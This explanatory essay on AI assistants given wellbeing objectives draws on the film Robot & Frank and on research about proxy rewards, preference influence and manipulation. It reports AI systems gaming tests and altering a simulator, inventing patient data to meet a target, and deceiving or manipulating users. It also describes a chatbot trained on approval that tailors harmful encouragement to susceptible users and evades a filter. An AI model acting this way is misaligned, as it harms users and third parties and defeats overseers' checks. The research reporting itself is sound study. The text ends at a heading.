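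Objective list theories hold that some things are good or bad for people whether or not they want them. Parfit's examples of good things include moral goodness, knowledge and the development of one's abilities, and his examples of bad things include being deceived or manipulated. If moral goodness is on the list, a burglary can be bad for the burglar even though he wants it and enjoys it. If the damage to his character takes off 3 points, the burglary's score falls from 9.0 to 6.0, below the club's. The burglary also develops his abilities, though, which would raise its score.

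Burton and colleagues rely on something like the idea that virtue is part of a person's own good when they write that the robot harmed Frank's moral wellbeing. Socrates, Plato and Aristotle all held this idea in some form. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Aristotle's main argument appears to conflate what is good for a person with what is morally good, and someone could accept that a good human being is virtuous while denying that virtue is best for him.

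Even if the ancients were right that stealing damages the thief, the 3 points measure only that damage and not the victim's loss. When Frank's robot takes the sculpture from the shop on its own initiative, Frank has done nothing wrong, so protecting his character gives the robot no reason to leave the sculpture there.

All of these theories share this gap because they describe what is good for one person. Jake's loss counts only if it affects the user's pleasures, wishes or character. Utilitarianism does count Jake directly, since it adds up everyone's wellbeing. But Hunter did not buy a utilitarian robot, and such a robot might well leave Frank to his unhealthy diet and help somebody who needed it more.

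### Could the designer write in everything that matters?

A designer can add missing harms to the objective, but only those they have thought of. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund and colleagues accept that a designer can usually rule out a particular failure after finding it, but they argue that there are too many possible failures to list in advance. They imagine a coding agent that runs an electricity grid and scores well when there are few outages and the software passes its simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the thresholds that trigger them, then alters the simulator so that the tests still pass.

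Their theorem puts a number on how much a designer would have to specify. It concerns an agent that knows its environment and picks whatever scores highest on a proxy for the designer's real preferences. If the result is to be at least as good as some safety threshold, the proxy must contain a minimum amount of information about those preferences:

information in bits ≥ (1 / *p*) × *D*

Each outcome has some chance that a capable agent could bring it about, averaged over the environments the agent might face. Here *p* is the highest of these chances. *D* measures the distance between the safety threshold and the poor result that the agent would get by pursuing an arbitrary goal. Roughly, *D* is how hard it is to point out a safe outcome, and 1/*p* is the number of safe outcomes the designer must point out, because any one of them may be impossible.

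How demanding this is depends on the numbers. If *p* is one in a million, the threshold is 0.5 out of a maximum of 1, and an arbitrary goal yields about 0.01, then *D* is about 2.3 bits and the minimum is 2.3 million bits. That is under 300 kilobytes, less than a typical phone photo. Marklund and colleagues get prohibitive amounts because they suppose that describing a single outcome for the coding agent could take terabytes, and that the designer would need to describe millions or billions of outcomes.

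The theorem also assumes that the values of different outcomes are independent, so an agent that learns it is bad to rob Jake learns nothing about robbing his neighbour. Marklund and colleagues call this a limitation and prove a second version in which the agent generalises perfectly within a group of similar outcomes but not at all between groups. People and language models generalise much better than that. The theorem is a good reason to distrust a hand-written list of harms, but a weaker reason to distrust an assistant that already broadly understands what people mind.

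In their model, simple or random behaviour is safe, and the danger comes from competence. This fits the film well, since a robot that could suggest only gardening and jigsaws would have bored Frank but would not have put anyone's jewels at risk.

### When the means becomes the goal

In the four-plan example, the assistant improves its user's health but leaves other people worse off. An assistant can also fail its own user by valuing a step towards health as if it were health itself.

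*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) starts with an example in which Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream. She may like vegetables, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health. An assistant can't tell which from watching her choose. If it wrongly assumes she likes them, it will keep serving her vegetables when she would have been happier with a healthier ice cream.

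The model has three states. Each step in the *common state* is worth 0. The *instrumental goal* is unpleasant in itself, worth −1 per step, but it is the only way to reach the *terminal goal*, which is worth a large amount *M*. At each step the agent can stay or try to move. A move from the common state to the instrumental goal succeeds only with a small probability ε. A move from the instrumental goal always reaches the terminal goal, and the agent always returns from there to the common state.

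With *M* = 100 and ε = 0.01, an agent that always tries to move spends an average of 100 steps in the common state, one at the instrumental goal and one at the terminal goal. Its total reward over those 102 steps is 100 − 1 = 99, or about 0.97 per step. This matches the best possible average that Marklund and colleagues derive, ε(*M* − 1)/(1 + 2ε).

Suppose that the proxy is correct except that it awards *M*/20, here 5 points, for being at the instrumental goal. An agent that keeps moving earns (5 + 100)/102, or about 1.03 proxy points per step. Staying at the instrumental goal earns 5 per step, so the agent stays there forever. Its true average is then −1, the worst result possible in this model. Even a proxy reward of 1 point for the instrumental goal, a hundredth of the reward for the terminal goal, would be enough to make it stay.

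Marklund and colleagues call this kind of error *conflation*. They distinguish the reward *r* of a state, which is what the state is worth in itself, from its value *V*, which also includes the rewards it is likely to lead to. The instrumental goal has a low reward and a high value. A proxy *r̂* conflates the two if, apart from a change of scale and starting point, it is a mixture of them:

*c r̂* + *k* = (1 − β)*r* + β*V*

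The constants *c* (which must be positive) and *k* rescale and shift the proxy without changing which policy scores best. β is the degree of conflation and ranges from just above 0 to 1. In the worked example, the 5-point error corresponds to a β of about 6%, and any β above roughly 2% traps the agent.

Their Theorem 1 generalises this. For any minimum degree of conflation, however slight, every policy that maximises the proxy gets a true average of −1 if *M* is large enough and ε small enough. This is because a small ε makes the terminal goal so rare that even a huge reward there adds little to the average, while the agent can collect a modest reward for the instrumental goal at every step.

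Designers can easily produce conflation by accident. They often have a system learn its reward from people's choices between two courses of events. People choose with the future in mind, but a common learning method assumes that they respond only to what each course of events is worth in itself. Marklund and colleagues prove that when people compare single steps in this way, the method, given enough data, learns the value and treats it as the reward, which is conflation of 100%. They also cite a 2018 experiment in which an agent learned the game *Montezuma's Revenge* from human feedback. To finish the level, the agent had to climb a ladder on the way to a key, but it climbed to the top rung and stayed there.

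The paper's closest example to a health coach is an imaginary AI therapist for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder. Therapists start by asking a patient to resist a compulsion for about a minute, then lengthen the time as the patient improves. A system that learned from therapists' transcripts might learn to pursue the one-minute exercise itself. A cured patient leaves and does no more exercises, so the system would best meet that goal by repeating short exercises indefinitely and never building up to a cure.

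The retired burglar's assistant could go wrong in the same way. Suppose his family approve whenever he spends an afternoon on locks, because it gets him out of his chair and might eventually let him live without help. The assistant learns that these afternoons are good. He can work on locks every day, whereas independence is rare and slow to arrive, and he will stop using the assistant once he has it. The assistant therefore fills his week with locks, even if he skips his physiotherapy, sees less of his family or gets no stronger. If it came to value the planning of burglaries in this way, it might keep him planning forever and never let him carry one out, which would keep Jake safe but harm the user.

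Health differs from the terminal goal in the model, which the agent can visit only briefly and rarely. Good health can last for years, so an assistant rewarded for every day its user is well has less reason to stay at an intermediate step. That problem is more plausible when the reward comes from a single event, such as a discharge from care, or when success ends the relationship. Marklund and colleagues say that Theorem 1 covers only the three-state example and that their definition is probably too strict for real systems. They expect the provider of such a therapist to fix the problem after noticing it, and then to encounter another one.

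### Wouldn't a competent assistant know better?

This argument assumes that the assistant takes its objective literally, and there is a good objection to that. When Hunter asks for his father's health to be improved, he doesn't add "without robbing the neighbours" because no competent listener would need to hear it. A human carer with the same instructions would not plan a heist. Today's assistants run mostly on language models, which are trained on an enormous amount of human writing and can readily recognise that burglary is wrong. Frank's robot can define stealing but has no thoughts about having done it, which makes it rather dated in that respect.

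The objection holds for a direct request, because an assistant that understands what people normally mean has much more guidance than a health score would give it. But the assistant also has to recognize the unstated limits in a particular situation and respect them while pursuing a goal.

AI models often miss requirements that the user hasn't stated. In *Implicit Intelligence*, Sirdeshmukh and Wetter (2026) gave 16 models 205 simple-looking requests with unstated requirements, such as protecting someone's privacy or avoiding an irreversible disaster. The models could discover these requirements by exploring their surroundings, but the best model passed 48.3% of the scenarios. Many of the requirements were subtler than a ban on burglary, so the result is better evidence about borderline cases than about crimes. *AM-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on 48 computer tasks with some of the information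 missing, scores finishing the task separately from respecting the intended limits, because an agent can finish a task without respecting them.

A model that knows a limit may still not respect it either. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025, later updated with 2026 models) tested 12 models in 40 workplace scenarios. Each scenario pressed the model to reach a target that was easiest to reach by breaking a rule. In one, a model had to invite at least 50 patients a day to a clinical trial, but was told to recruit only those who met the medical criteria. Only 30 did. The model treated the other 25 patients' test results as possible typing errors, replaced them with invented ones and continued with the task.

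Across the benchmark, the share of runs with a deliberate violation ranged from 0% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 62.8% for Grok 4.20, and it was at least 25% for 9 of the 12 models. Li and colleagues later asked the models that had committed violations to judge them, and most recognised over 80% of their own violations as unethical. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the same gap between what models know and what they do, and suggests that it is more worrying in moral matters than elsewhere.

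These figures don't estimate how often assistants misbehave in ordinary use. Li and colleagues built the scenarios to tempt the models, other language models did the judging, and no scenario involved a long relationship with a user. Newer models have since replaced most of the twelve, but that alone is not very reassuring. When Li and colleagues compared nine models with their predecessors, the violation rate fell for five and rose for four. Still, the result for Claude Opus 4.7 shows that a model can work under this sort of pressure without misbehaving, at least on these 40 scenarios.

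There is also evidence that stating which instruction takes priority can prevent cheating. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) reports an experiment in which coding agents had to follow a specification and also pass tests that contradicted it. Five of the models cheated, in 88% of the relevant runs. When the researchers added one sentence about which instruction took priority, no model cheated in 280 runs. The clinical trial recruiter had a rule and a target but was not told which took priority. Whether Hunter says that the law comes before his father's health may therefore matter more than whether he mentions the law.

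Suppose the assistant reliably refuses to help with crimes. That rules out the burglary but leaves many other harmful means. Imagine a man of 74 who used to race motorcycles. Rebuilding one and riding it would get him out of the house, strengthen his grip and put him back in touch with old friends. It might also kill him. No law forbids it, and competent listeners would disagree about whether "improve his health" rules it out. Unstated limits work best where everyone would have stated the same ones, but here his son may have meant "nothing dangerous", while the man would accept almost anything except boredom. An assistant with a health objective will at least weigh the risk to the rider, but that objective gives it no reason to weigh the risk to a cyclist coming the other way.

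Plans that unfold over months are harder still to catch, because every step can be innocent. Suppose an assistant suggests a lock-picking club to a retired burglar, which is legal in many places. Some weeks later it proposes evening walks in a wealthy part of town, then a memory exercise in which he notes which houses have alarms and when the lights go out. It also encourages him to chat with the security guard for company. Each suggestion is good for his fitness, memory or mood, and an assistant that checks them one at a time for wrongdoing will approve them all. The assistant need not be planning a burglary. If it keeps whichever suggestions hold his interest, it may well end up with these, and he can think of the burglary himself.

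## When does encouragement become manipulation?

An assistant that keeps trying things to hold a user's interest will probably change what interests them over a period of months. It then becomes hard to judge whether the assistant has served the user well, because it may have produced some of the wishes it satisfies. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) gives the example of Alice, who has health problems and asks her AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. She later tells it to forget all that and help her order fast food.

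### Which Alice counts?

The earlier Alice has a strong case, since this is the request she told the assistant to refuse. *The Privacy Paradox Is a Misnomer* (2026) distinguishes between two kinds of people who know their choices may change. Those who expect temptation want to bind themselves, for example by leaving their credit cards at home when they go to a casino. Those who are merely unsure about the future prefer to stay flexible. Alice asked the assistant to bind her, so she probably expected temptation.

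But the later Alice may know something the earlier one didn't. Perhaps her doctor has told her her blood tests are fine, or six months of salads have made her miserable. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), a paper on AI systems that learn from people's moral judgements, distinguishes legitimate changes of preference from illegitimate ones. A change has a stronger claim to legitimacy if the person has thought the matter through than if they have stopped considering some of the information. By that standard, the assistant should find out why Alice changed her mind before it orders anything.

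Carroll and colleagues complicate this with a case in which training rewards the assistant for Alice's future satisfaction, and soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than encouraging her to eat well. The assistant soothes her, and she ends up eating fast food without guilt. She is truly satisfied, although the earlier Alice would be horrified. Asking her why she changed her mind no longer helps much, because the assistant caused the change.

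### A model of changing wants

Reinforcement learning normally assumes one fixed reward function. Carroll and colleagues replace it with a *dynamic-reward Markov decision process*, or DR-MDP, which has five parts:

*M* = ⟨*S*, Θ, *A*, *T*, *R*θ⟩

*S* is the set of possible states of the world, such as what is in Alice's fridge, and *A* is the set of actions the assistant can take. Θ is the set of *cognitive states* the person might be in. A cognitive state θ includes anything that affects how the person judges an action, including preferences, beliefs and moods. *T* gives the probability of each next state of the world and each next cognitive state, given the current ones and the assistant's action. *R*θ is the score a person in cognitive state θ would give to an action and its result.

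Unlike in the ordinary model, the assistant's actions can change θ, and each Alice can give the same hamburger a different score. If no single policy is best under every θ the person could reach, Carroll and colleagues call the situation *normatively ambiguous*, and someone has to decide whose scores to use.

To define influence, they compare what the person would come to want with the assistant and without it. Let ξ stand for the sequence of cognitive states the person passes through, and let π₀ be the policy of always doing nothing. A policy π influences the person if

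P(ξ | π) ≠ P(ξ | π₀)

An objective creates an *influence incentive* if every optimal policy under it influences the person in this sense. The assistant doesn't need to intend the influence, which may be a by-product of its other behavior. Influence also isn't always bad, since a good teacher has plenty of it. The definition requires a clear idea of what "doing nothing" means, which Carroll and colleagues accept can be hard to define for a real system.

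### Bob and Diana

Bob dislikes conspiracy theories. At each step, an assistant can either show him some or do nothing. Showing them turns him into a believer, and doing nothing turns him back. In his ordinary state, Bob rates being shown conspiracy theories at −100 and being left alone at 10. As a believer, he rates being shown more at 100 and being left alone at −100.

Suppose the assistant maximises *real-time reward*, the sum of the scores that Bob gives at each step according to who he is at that step:

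Σ *R*θₜ(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ, *s*ₜ₊₁)

Here *s*ₜ and *a*ₜ are the state of the world and the assistant's action at step *t*, and θₜ is Bob's cognitive state. The first showing loses 100 points because Bob scores it in his ordinary state, and every later showing gains 100.

| Steps counted | Always show | Never show |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −100 | 10 |
| 2 | 0 | 20 |
| 3 | 100 | 30 |
| 4 | 200 | 40 |

From three steps onwards, the best policy is to convert Bob. (If he gave 0 to being left alone, the two policies would tie over two steps, and conversion would still win from three.)

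If Bob really hates the idea of becoming a conspiracy theorist, one could argue that his first score should be far lower than −100. Carroll and colleagues reply that the believer could then raise his own scores to compensate, and the two Bobs would keep adjusting their scores forever. Adding up the scores also assumes that 100 points mean the same to both Bobs, which is questionable.

In the next example, Diana is tired and scrolling through her phone on the couch. An AI personal trainer can nudge her to work out. She doesn't want it to, but once she has some energy, she is glad of the nudges and wants more. Her scores are identical to Bob's, yet many people would want the trainer to nudge Diana and the other assistant to leave Bob alone.

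Carroll and colleagues conclude that even if each case has a right answer, it may not be possible to work it out from the scores. This is a problem for an assistant with a wellbeing objective, which could get the same score whether it treats its user as the trainer treats Diana or as the other assistant treats Bob. Carroll and colleagues partly accept that the model just needs more detail, such as how each change of mind came about, but they doubt that designers could collect everything relevant.

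### Eight objectives, each with a flaw

If real-time reward is the wrong objective, a designer can let a different version of the person do the scoring. Carroll and colleagues compare eight options.

| Objective | Who scores each step | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at that step | Makes it worthwhile to turn people into someone easier to please |
| Final reward | The person at the end | Ignores earlier objections, so converting Bob pays even over one step |
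| Initial reward | The person at the start | Locks in early wishes and can make the later person miserable |
| Natural shifts reward | The person they would have become without the assistant | Gives up on improving that course and can still reward bad influence |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at that step, if their wants develop as they would have anyway | Often allows only inaction |
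| Myopic reward | The person now, ignoring all later steps | Allows clickbait and makes the assistant less capable |
| Privileged reward | The version that the designer considers correct | Someone has to choose that version, and serving it can still change the person |
| ParetoUD | Every version, each comparing the policy with inaction | Often allows only inaction |

Some of these objectives resemble those of systems already in use. A recommender that learns from clicks roughly maximises real-time reward. The standard way of training chatbots, in which people compare finished answers, is closer to maximising final reward. If an answer flatters or misleads the person rating it, the rating comes from someone the answer has already influenced.

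Initial reward is less safe than it sounds, because an assistant that judges outcomes only by what a user originally wanted can still have a reason to change what he wants. Carroll and colleagues show this with a counterexample adapted from Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even though it wouldn't make him happy. An assistant that serves this ambition urges him into poetry, which changes what he wants, and keeps him there even though Derek the poet hates it and rates every step −10.

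ParetoUD, short for Pareto-unambiguous desirability, is the most cautious of the eight. A policy passes the test only if every version of the person likes it at least as much as inaction:

EUθ(π) ≥ EUθ(π₀) for every θ in Θ

EUθ is the expected total score according to θ. Among the policies that pass, the assistant must pick one that it can't improve for one version of the person without making it worse for another. Inaction always passes the test and is often the only policy that does. The test rules out the conspiracy theories because ordinary Bob vetoes them, but it also rules out the nudges because tired Diana vetoes those. A health coach under this rule could do very little for people who are sometimes in a mood to be left alone.

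The rule also allows some strange things. Charlie drinks one unit of water a day and wants to drink two, but he always falls one short of his target. An assistant can make him anxious about dehydration so that he aims for three and drinks two. ParetoUD selects this policy. The anxious Charlie rates his day −5, while the original Charlie rated his −1, but both would rather Charlie drank two units than one. Carroll and colleagues mark the result as hard to assess. The test forbids a trainer from nudging Diana but allows an assistant to scare Charlie because it depends mostly on results rather than methods.

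### Why a short horizon is only a partial cure

An assistant with a horizon of only two steps has no incentive to influence Bob. A shorter horizon can remove an influence incentive in two ways. Some influence takes many steps, so an assistant with a shorter horizon never learns to carry it out. Other influence is possible straight away, but the reward it loses at first isn't made up within the horizon, as in Bob's case. Carroll and colleagues also prove a theorem about a simple model in which the person can change only once, and permanently. If the long-run average real-time reward is higher after the change than it could ever be without it, a long enough horizon always creates an influence incentive.

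But some influence is rewarded immediately. Clickbait scores highly when readers click and leaves them disillusioned afterwards, so an assistant that optimizes only for the next step chooses it, while one that optimizes over more steps mostly avoids it. YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait.

The two effects can also occur together. In one of Carroll and colleagues' constructed examples, doing nothing earns 1 point per step. Influence loses 10 points in each of the first two steps, then earns 9, 8, 7 and so on, with the points per step eventually falling below zero. A hobby that slowly becomes an obsession might follow this pattern.

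| Steps counted | Influence | Doing nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 5 |
| 6 | 10 | 6 |
| 15 | 19 | 15 |
| 16 | 15 | 16 |

The assistant chooses influence if its horizon is between six and fifteen steps. Cutting the horizon from twenty steps to ten would therefore create the problem, while cutting it to five would avoid it. It's hard to know in advance which effect a cut will have, and a short horizon has another drawback. In the earlier comparison of nagging with herons, the assistant that counted only one day chose nagging.

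### Limiting influence instead of avoiding it

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, build on this model but start from the view that AI systems will inevitably shape what people want. They complain that ParetoUD would often recommend inaction, and they propose five limits on influence instead. The assistant should not set a person's short-term wants against their deeper values. The person should endorse the result afterwards. The assistant should not make factual errors worse where those errors shape what the person wants. When it is unsure what someone wants, it should keep their options open. And the total amount of influence should stay within a budget:

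Σ Δₜ ≤ *B*, and Δₜ ≤ δ for every step *t*

Δₜ is the distance between what the person is likely to want at step *t* with the assistant and what they would want under some baseline. *B* is the total budget, and δ stops the assistant from using too much of it at once. The baseline can be something other than inaction. For an educational program, Kanwal and Tran suggest a human tutor. One could compare Diana's AI trainer with a human trainer, and a few nudges would then look quite ordinary.

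These limits are more useful together than separately. Later endorsement alone would not protect Bob, because he is delighted once he believes, but the rule about factual errors would. That rule would also stop the assistant from falsely reassuring Alice, though not from telling her truthfully that an occasional burger will do her little harm. Kanwal and Tran leave open how to measure these quantities, where to set the thresholds and which baseline to use. Their proposal is a sketch, and nobody has yet tested it on a real assistant.

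*Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* (2025) asks whether an AI companion should cater to its user's immediate wishes or challenge them for the user's long-term benefit. It also raises the concern that people may retreat from human company into an easier relationship with a machine, which would matter a good deal for an assistant meant to improve someone's mental health. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) considers a whole population whose values keep changing, rather than one user.

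Kanwal and Tran's limits mainly concern effects on the user. Frank was a burglar long before his son bought the robot, so the robot could help him rob Jake while staying within a small influence budget. A limit on changing people's wants is therefore easy to meet for an assistant that enlists desires the user already has, and it doesn't protect third parties.

### Using a desire and creating one

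The client who walks to the marsh loved birds before she installed the walking program. When the program mentions the herons, it gives her a true fact relevant to that interest. If it kept telling her that other birdwatchers were getting ahead of her, until she went out at dawn from anxiety, it would be inflating her desire. If it invented a rare bird sighting, she would walk just as far, but for a false reason.

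The example of the four plans shows why an assistant might try to change a user's desires instead of only using existing ones. The retired burglar had a 40% chance of sticking to the walking group, so its expected gain was 4.8 points, compared with 9.0 for burglary. If the assistant could change what he wants and so raise that chance to 90%, the walking group's expected gain would be 12 × 0.9 = 10.8 points. It would then be the best plan, and the assistant would encourage it instead of the theft of Jake's jewels.

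Whether the assistant has wronged the burglar depends on how it raised the chance. It might introduce him to a retired locksmith who walks with the group, which gives him a real reason to go, or it might invent a lonely widow in the group and tell him she asks after him every week. Both methods score 10.8. A strict ban on creating new desires could push the assistant towards worse plans, because it would have to work with the desires people already have, including a desire to burgle.

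It also matters whether the user knows about the incentive. The people whose audio novels stayed locked up at the gym knew about the arrangement. An app that secretly stopped a user's favourite podcast from loading at home would create almost the same incentive and might produce just as many workouts. But the user couldn't decide whether she wanted the incentive, and she might waste an evening trying to fix her phone.

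### Three accounts of manipulation

Philosophers usually place manipulation between rational persuasion and coercion, as *Manipulation* (Todd, 2013) does. *Manipulation in Politics* (Noggle, 2021) describes it as a means of getting someone to do something they were not initially inclined to do. Good advice can also do this, so an account of manipulation needs to explain what makes manipulation wrong.

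One answer is that encouragement becomes manipulation when it deliberately circumvents or weakens someone's capacity to reason. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) defines manipulation this way and treats deception as a special case. *CogManip* (2026), a test of manipulative behaviour in chatbots, uses a similar definition but adds that the influence is covert and serves the manipulator's own goals. Requiring secrecy seems too strict. If a daughter tells her father that she will make him feel guilty until he goes for a walk, and then does it, many people would call that manipulation even though she hid nothing.

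*Manipulative Actions* (Noggle, 1996) argues that a person manipulates someone by trying to make their beliefs, desires or emotions depart from the ideals that the manipulator thinks should govern them. On this account, the daughter is manipulating her father if she thinks he has done nothing to feel guilty about, but she is only being harsh if she sincerely thinks he should feel guilty.

Michael Klenk gives a third account, in which carelessness is what makes influence manipulative. He argues that a manipulator uses whatever method works and doesn't care whether it shows the other person a good reason to act. The research agenda *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) draws on his paper *(Online) Manipulation: Sometimes Hidden, Always Careless*.

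The robot's story about its memory is manipulative on all three accounts. Frank wrongly believes that being wiped would matter to the robot, so he is reasoning from bad information. The robot doesn't value its memory, so it would itself consider Frank's pity misplaced. And the robot chose the story because it would get him walking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) lists making someone feel guilty and stirring up unwarranted emotions among typical tactics, and the robot's story does a little of both.

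The heron coach passes the first two tests. Herons do feed at the marsh, and a user who loves birds has good reason to go see them. The coach might not mention that it is trying to get her to walk, but she installed a walking program and can probably guess.

The third account, Klenk's, is stricter. Suppose the program chooses its sentences only by the number of steps they produce. It mentioned real herons because that worked, and it would have mentioned an imaginary bird if that had worked better. On Klenk's view this is manipulation, even though the sentence is true and useful and would be innocent coming from a friend. That seems too harsh on the sentence but about right as a warning about the program. An assistant that chooses what to say only by its results is careless about whether it is true, and could mislead its user whenever a falsehood would motivate them better.

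Surprisingly, none of the accounts clearly condemns the burglary as manipulation. Frank knows what burglary is, he wants to do it, and the robot has told him openly that he needs a project. One could argue that the robot exploits judgement weakened by dementia, or that it inflated an old desire by bringing him the sculpture he had failed to steal. The robot did influence him by Carroll and colleagues' definition, since without it he would probably have gone on pocketing trinkets. But if Frank had a perfect memory and had proposed every detail himself, the robot would not be manipulating him, and Jake would still lose his jewels. A rule against manipulation would therefore forbid the lie and the imaginary bird, but it might well allow the burglary.

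### Lying to patients for their own good

One could defend the robot's lie on the grounds that Frank needed exercise and the lie got him to take some. Writers on robot care disagree about whether such a defence can ever succeed. Matthias (2015) argues in *Robot lies in health care* that it sometimes can. He examines how deception affects trust and a patient's autonomy, and derives four criteria that a robot's deception must meet to be permissible. He argues that deceiving the patient is even the right thing to do in some cases.

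In *Robot Betrayal*, Danaher argues that people confuse three kinds of deception. In *external state deception*, the robot misleads someone about the world, for example about their health. In *superficial state deception*, it gives the impression of an ability or feeling that it lacks. In *hidden state deception*, it conceals an ability or inner state that it has, for example by politely turning its eyes away while a hidden camera keeps recording.

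Danaher is fairly relaxed about superficial states. He argues that nobody can look directly into another mind, so behaviour is the best evidence of feeling in robots as well as people. If a robot behaves affectionately, consistently and over a wide enough range of situations, its user may treat the affection as genuine. He considers hidden states much more serious, especially in a companion or carer. Such a robot builds a shared history with its user, as a friend would, and therefore owes the user loyalty. If it hides something that works against the user, it commits a kind of betrayal.

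The film's lie doesn't fit neatly into one category. The robot pretends to care about its memory, which is superficial state deception. Danaher's leniency toward that kind of deception doesn't apply here, because the robot later contradicts itself by admitting that it doesn't care and urging Frank to erase the memory. It also hides that the story is a tactic. But Danaher's clearest cases of betrayal involve robots that work against their users, and this tactic serves Frank's health. He recommends asking whose motives a robot's signals really serve, and in this case Frank's son set the terms on which the robot looks after Frank's health.

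The best case for lying involves a different patient, such as a woman with advanced dementia who asks every evening when her husband will be home. He died ten years ago. If the robot tells her so, she grieves as if hearing it for the first time, forgets, and asks again the next day. If it says he is running late, she settles down to her supper. The lie spares her real suffering, she faces no decision that the truth would help her make, and she won't remember the lie long enough to feel betrayed.

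Danaher reports that the philosophers Alistair Isaac and Will Bridewell defend robot deception whenever it serves a greater good, just as most people admire someone who lied to the Nazis to protect Jews hiding in the basement. He also cites experiments in which people judged robots more by results than they did humans. He points out that these experiments used dilemmas about sacrificing one person to save several, so they are weak evidence of what people expect from a companion.

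The main argument against comforting lies is that a robot that tells them could tell other lies too. *Avoiding Improper Treatment of Persons with Dementia by Care Robots* (Cooney, Pashami and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot that cheers a patient up by telling her that her family will visit soon. The same robot might tell her that her treatment has been highly successful, to promote the care home or a drug company. A patient can't tell the kind lie from the commercial one, and a patient with dementia may be unable to check either. The paper suggests that a robot can distract a patient with something pleasant but should not hide the truth, because it could lose the patient's trust. For example, the robot could ask a widow what her husband was like, which might calm her without a lie, though it won't work every evening.

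Santa Clara University's *Older Adults, Carebots, and Deceit* adds that old people face more medical decisions than young people do, and more critical ones, so they have more to lose from false information. It also holds that manipulation is never justified. This rule is hard to accept in the widow's case if the only alternative is fresh grief every night. But a robot with a wellbeing objective would have to decide for itself which patients are like her, and every lie that seemed to improve someone's health would raise its score.

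Frank is quite different from the widow. He forgets things, but he understood what a walk was and had refused to take one. The lie about her husband comforts her, while the robot's lie was meant to overrule a decision that Frank could still make. Frank remembered the story and brought it up weeks later, and the truth disturbed him. The robot also didn't need to lie, at least in the long run, since Frank worked hard at picking locks without any story about the warehouse.

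## Do today's assistants encourage risky projects that users enjoy?

Today's chatbots sometimes encourage risky projects, but mainly because encouragement pleases people, and the project may not benefit the user at all. Most were trained on a score that roughly measures whether someone liked the answer, whereas Frank's robot chooses its words by their effect on his health.

### What developers reward

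The standard training method is *reinforcement learning from human feedback*. People compare answers and pick the one they prefer, and training makes similar answers more likely. In *We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being*, Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) accept that this works well when a rater can judge success immediately, as with a summary or a piece of code. It works less well for advice about a marriage, because the rater doesn't see how the marriage is going a year later.

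Developers also reward things other than users' approval. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists correctness, helpfulness, safety and agreement with the company's written rules, alongside whether users like the answers. None of them measures how a user is doing a month after the conversation.

Nobody appears to train a general-purpose chatbot on users' long-run wellbeing. Anderson and colleagues write that current alignment approaches do not make it a training target, and that companies rarely learn whether a conversation helped with the problem that prompted it. If a company did ask, and a user replied that her year had gone well, the company would still have to work out which of several hundred messages had helped, if any. Researchers call this the *credit-assignment problem*. A thumbs-up is far easier to train on because it arrives within seconds and refers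 to one answer.

The specialised exercise coaches are also not both free to choose their methods and judged by their results, so the evidence has to come from assistants that share only some of the film robot's features.

### A chatbot trained on approval

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what happens when training rewards only user approval. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that had already had safety training. It talked to users simulated by other language models, which rated conversations with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Training made answers like the approved ones more likely, and the researchers repeated the cycle until user satisfaction stopped rising.

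In the therapy setting used by Williams and colleagues, a user describes a strong wish to do something harmful, such as taking drugs, stealing or hurting someone, and approves if the chatbot supports it. In their advice setting, the user is undecided, for instance about whether to try smoking. The user then acts and rates the rest of the conversation. The researchers set up these users to have a good time if they chose the harmful option, so the chatbot got higher ratings by tipping them towards it.

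The original model behaved well except in some of the advice cases. Within a few rounds of training, it was encouraging the therapy users and telling them how to carry out what they had in mind. It learned to leave out the bad consequences when advising the undecided users, and far more of those users went ahead. Williams and colleagues found the same pattern in Google's Gemma-2 models, including one over three times the size of the original model.

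Few real people would reward a therapist for recommending violence, so the researchers reran the therapy setting with only 2% of users who would. The rest approved of sound advice. The chatbot learned to recognise the 2% from background information about them and encouraged only those users. Among 100 users, giving everyone sound advice would please 98, while tailoring the advice would please all 100. Training on approval rewards even that small gain.

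This kind of harm is hard to find because a tester who seems sensible gets sensible advice. On standard tests for toxicity and *sycophancy* (excessive agreement or flattery), the trained models often scored about the same as before. When only 2% of the users in training were susceptible, the scores did not differ at all.

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies, with disappointing results. First, they mixed ordinary safety examples into the training, up to three-quarters of the data. The chatbot still encouraged harm in the therapy setting but did better on the standard tests, so a developer could have believed the problem was fixed. They also had another model remove harmful conversations from the training data, which often helped. But in another setting, where the chatbot had learned to claim falsely that a failed travel booking had gone through, the filter stopped the lie and the chatbot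 learned to talk users out of the trip instead, for example by casting doubt on the weather in New York, which looks harmless to a filter.

One of the trained models came closest to resembling Frank's robot when Williams and colleagues let it write out private reasoning before it answered. It almost always justified its harmful encouragement by the user's own wellbeing, and it was often willing to deceive people for their supposed benefit, even though the training had rewarded only approval. The researchers call this motivated reasoning, and they caution that a model's written reasoning may not be what drives its answers. Either way, an assistant's statement that a risky project is good for someone is weak evidence that it is.

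These 2024 experiments used small models and no real people, and Williams and colleagues admit that the advice setting is unrealistic. They also tried rewarding the chatbot over as many as ten steps, but training became too unstable to show much, so we can learn little from the results about an assistant that plans over weeks. The experiments show that approval can produce this behaviour, but not how often it does so in products that people use.

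### The update that users liked

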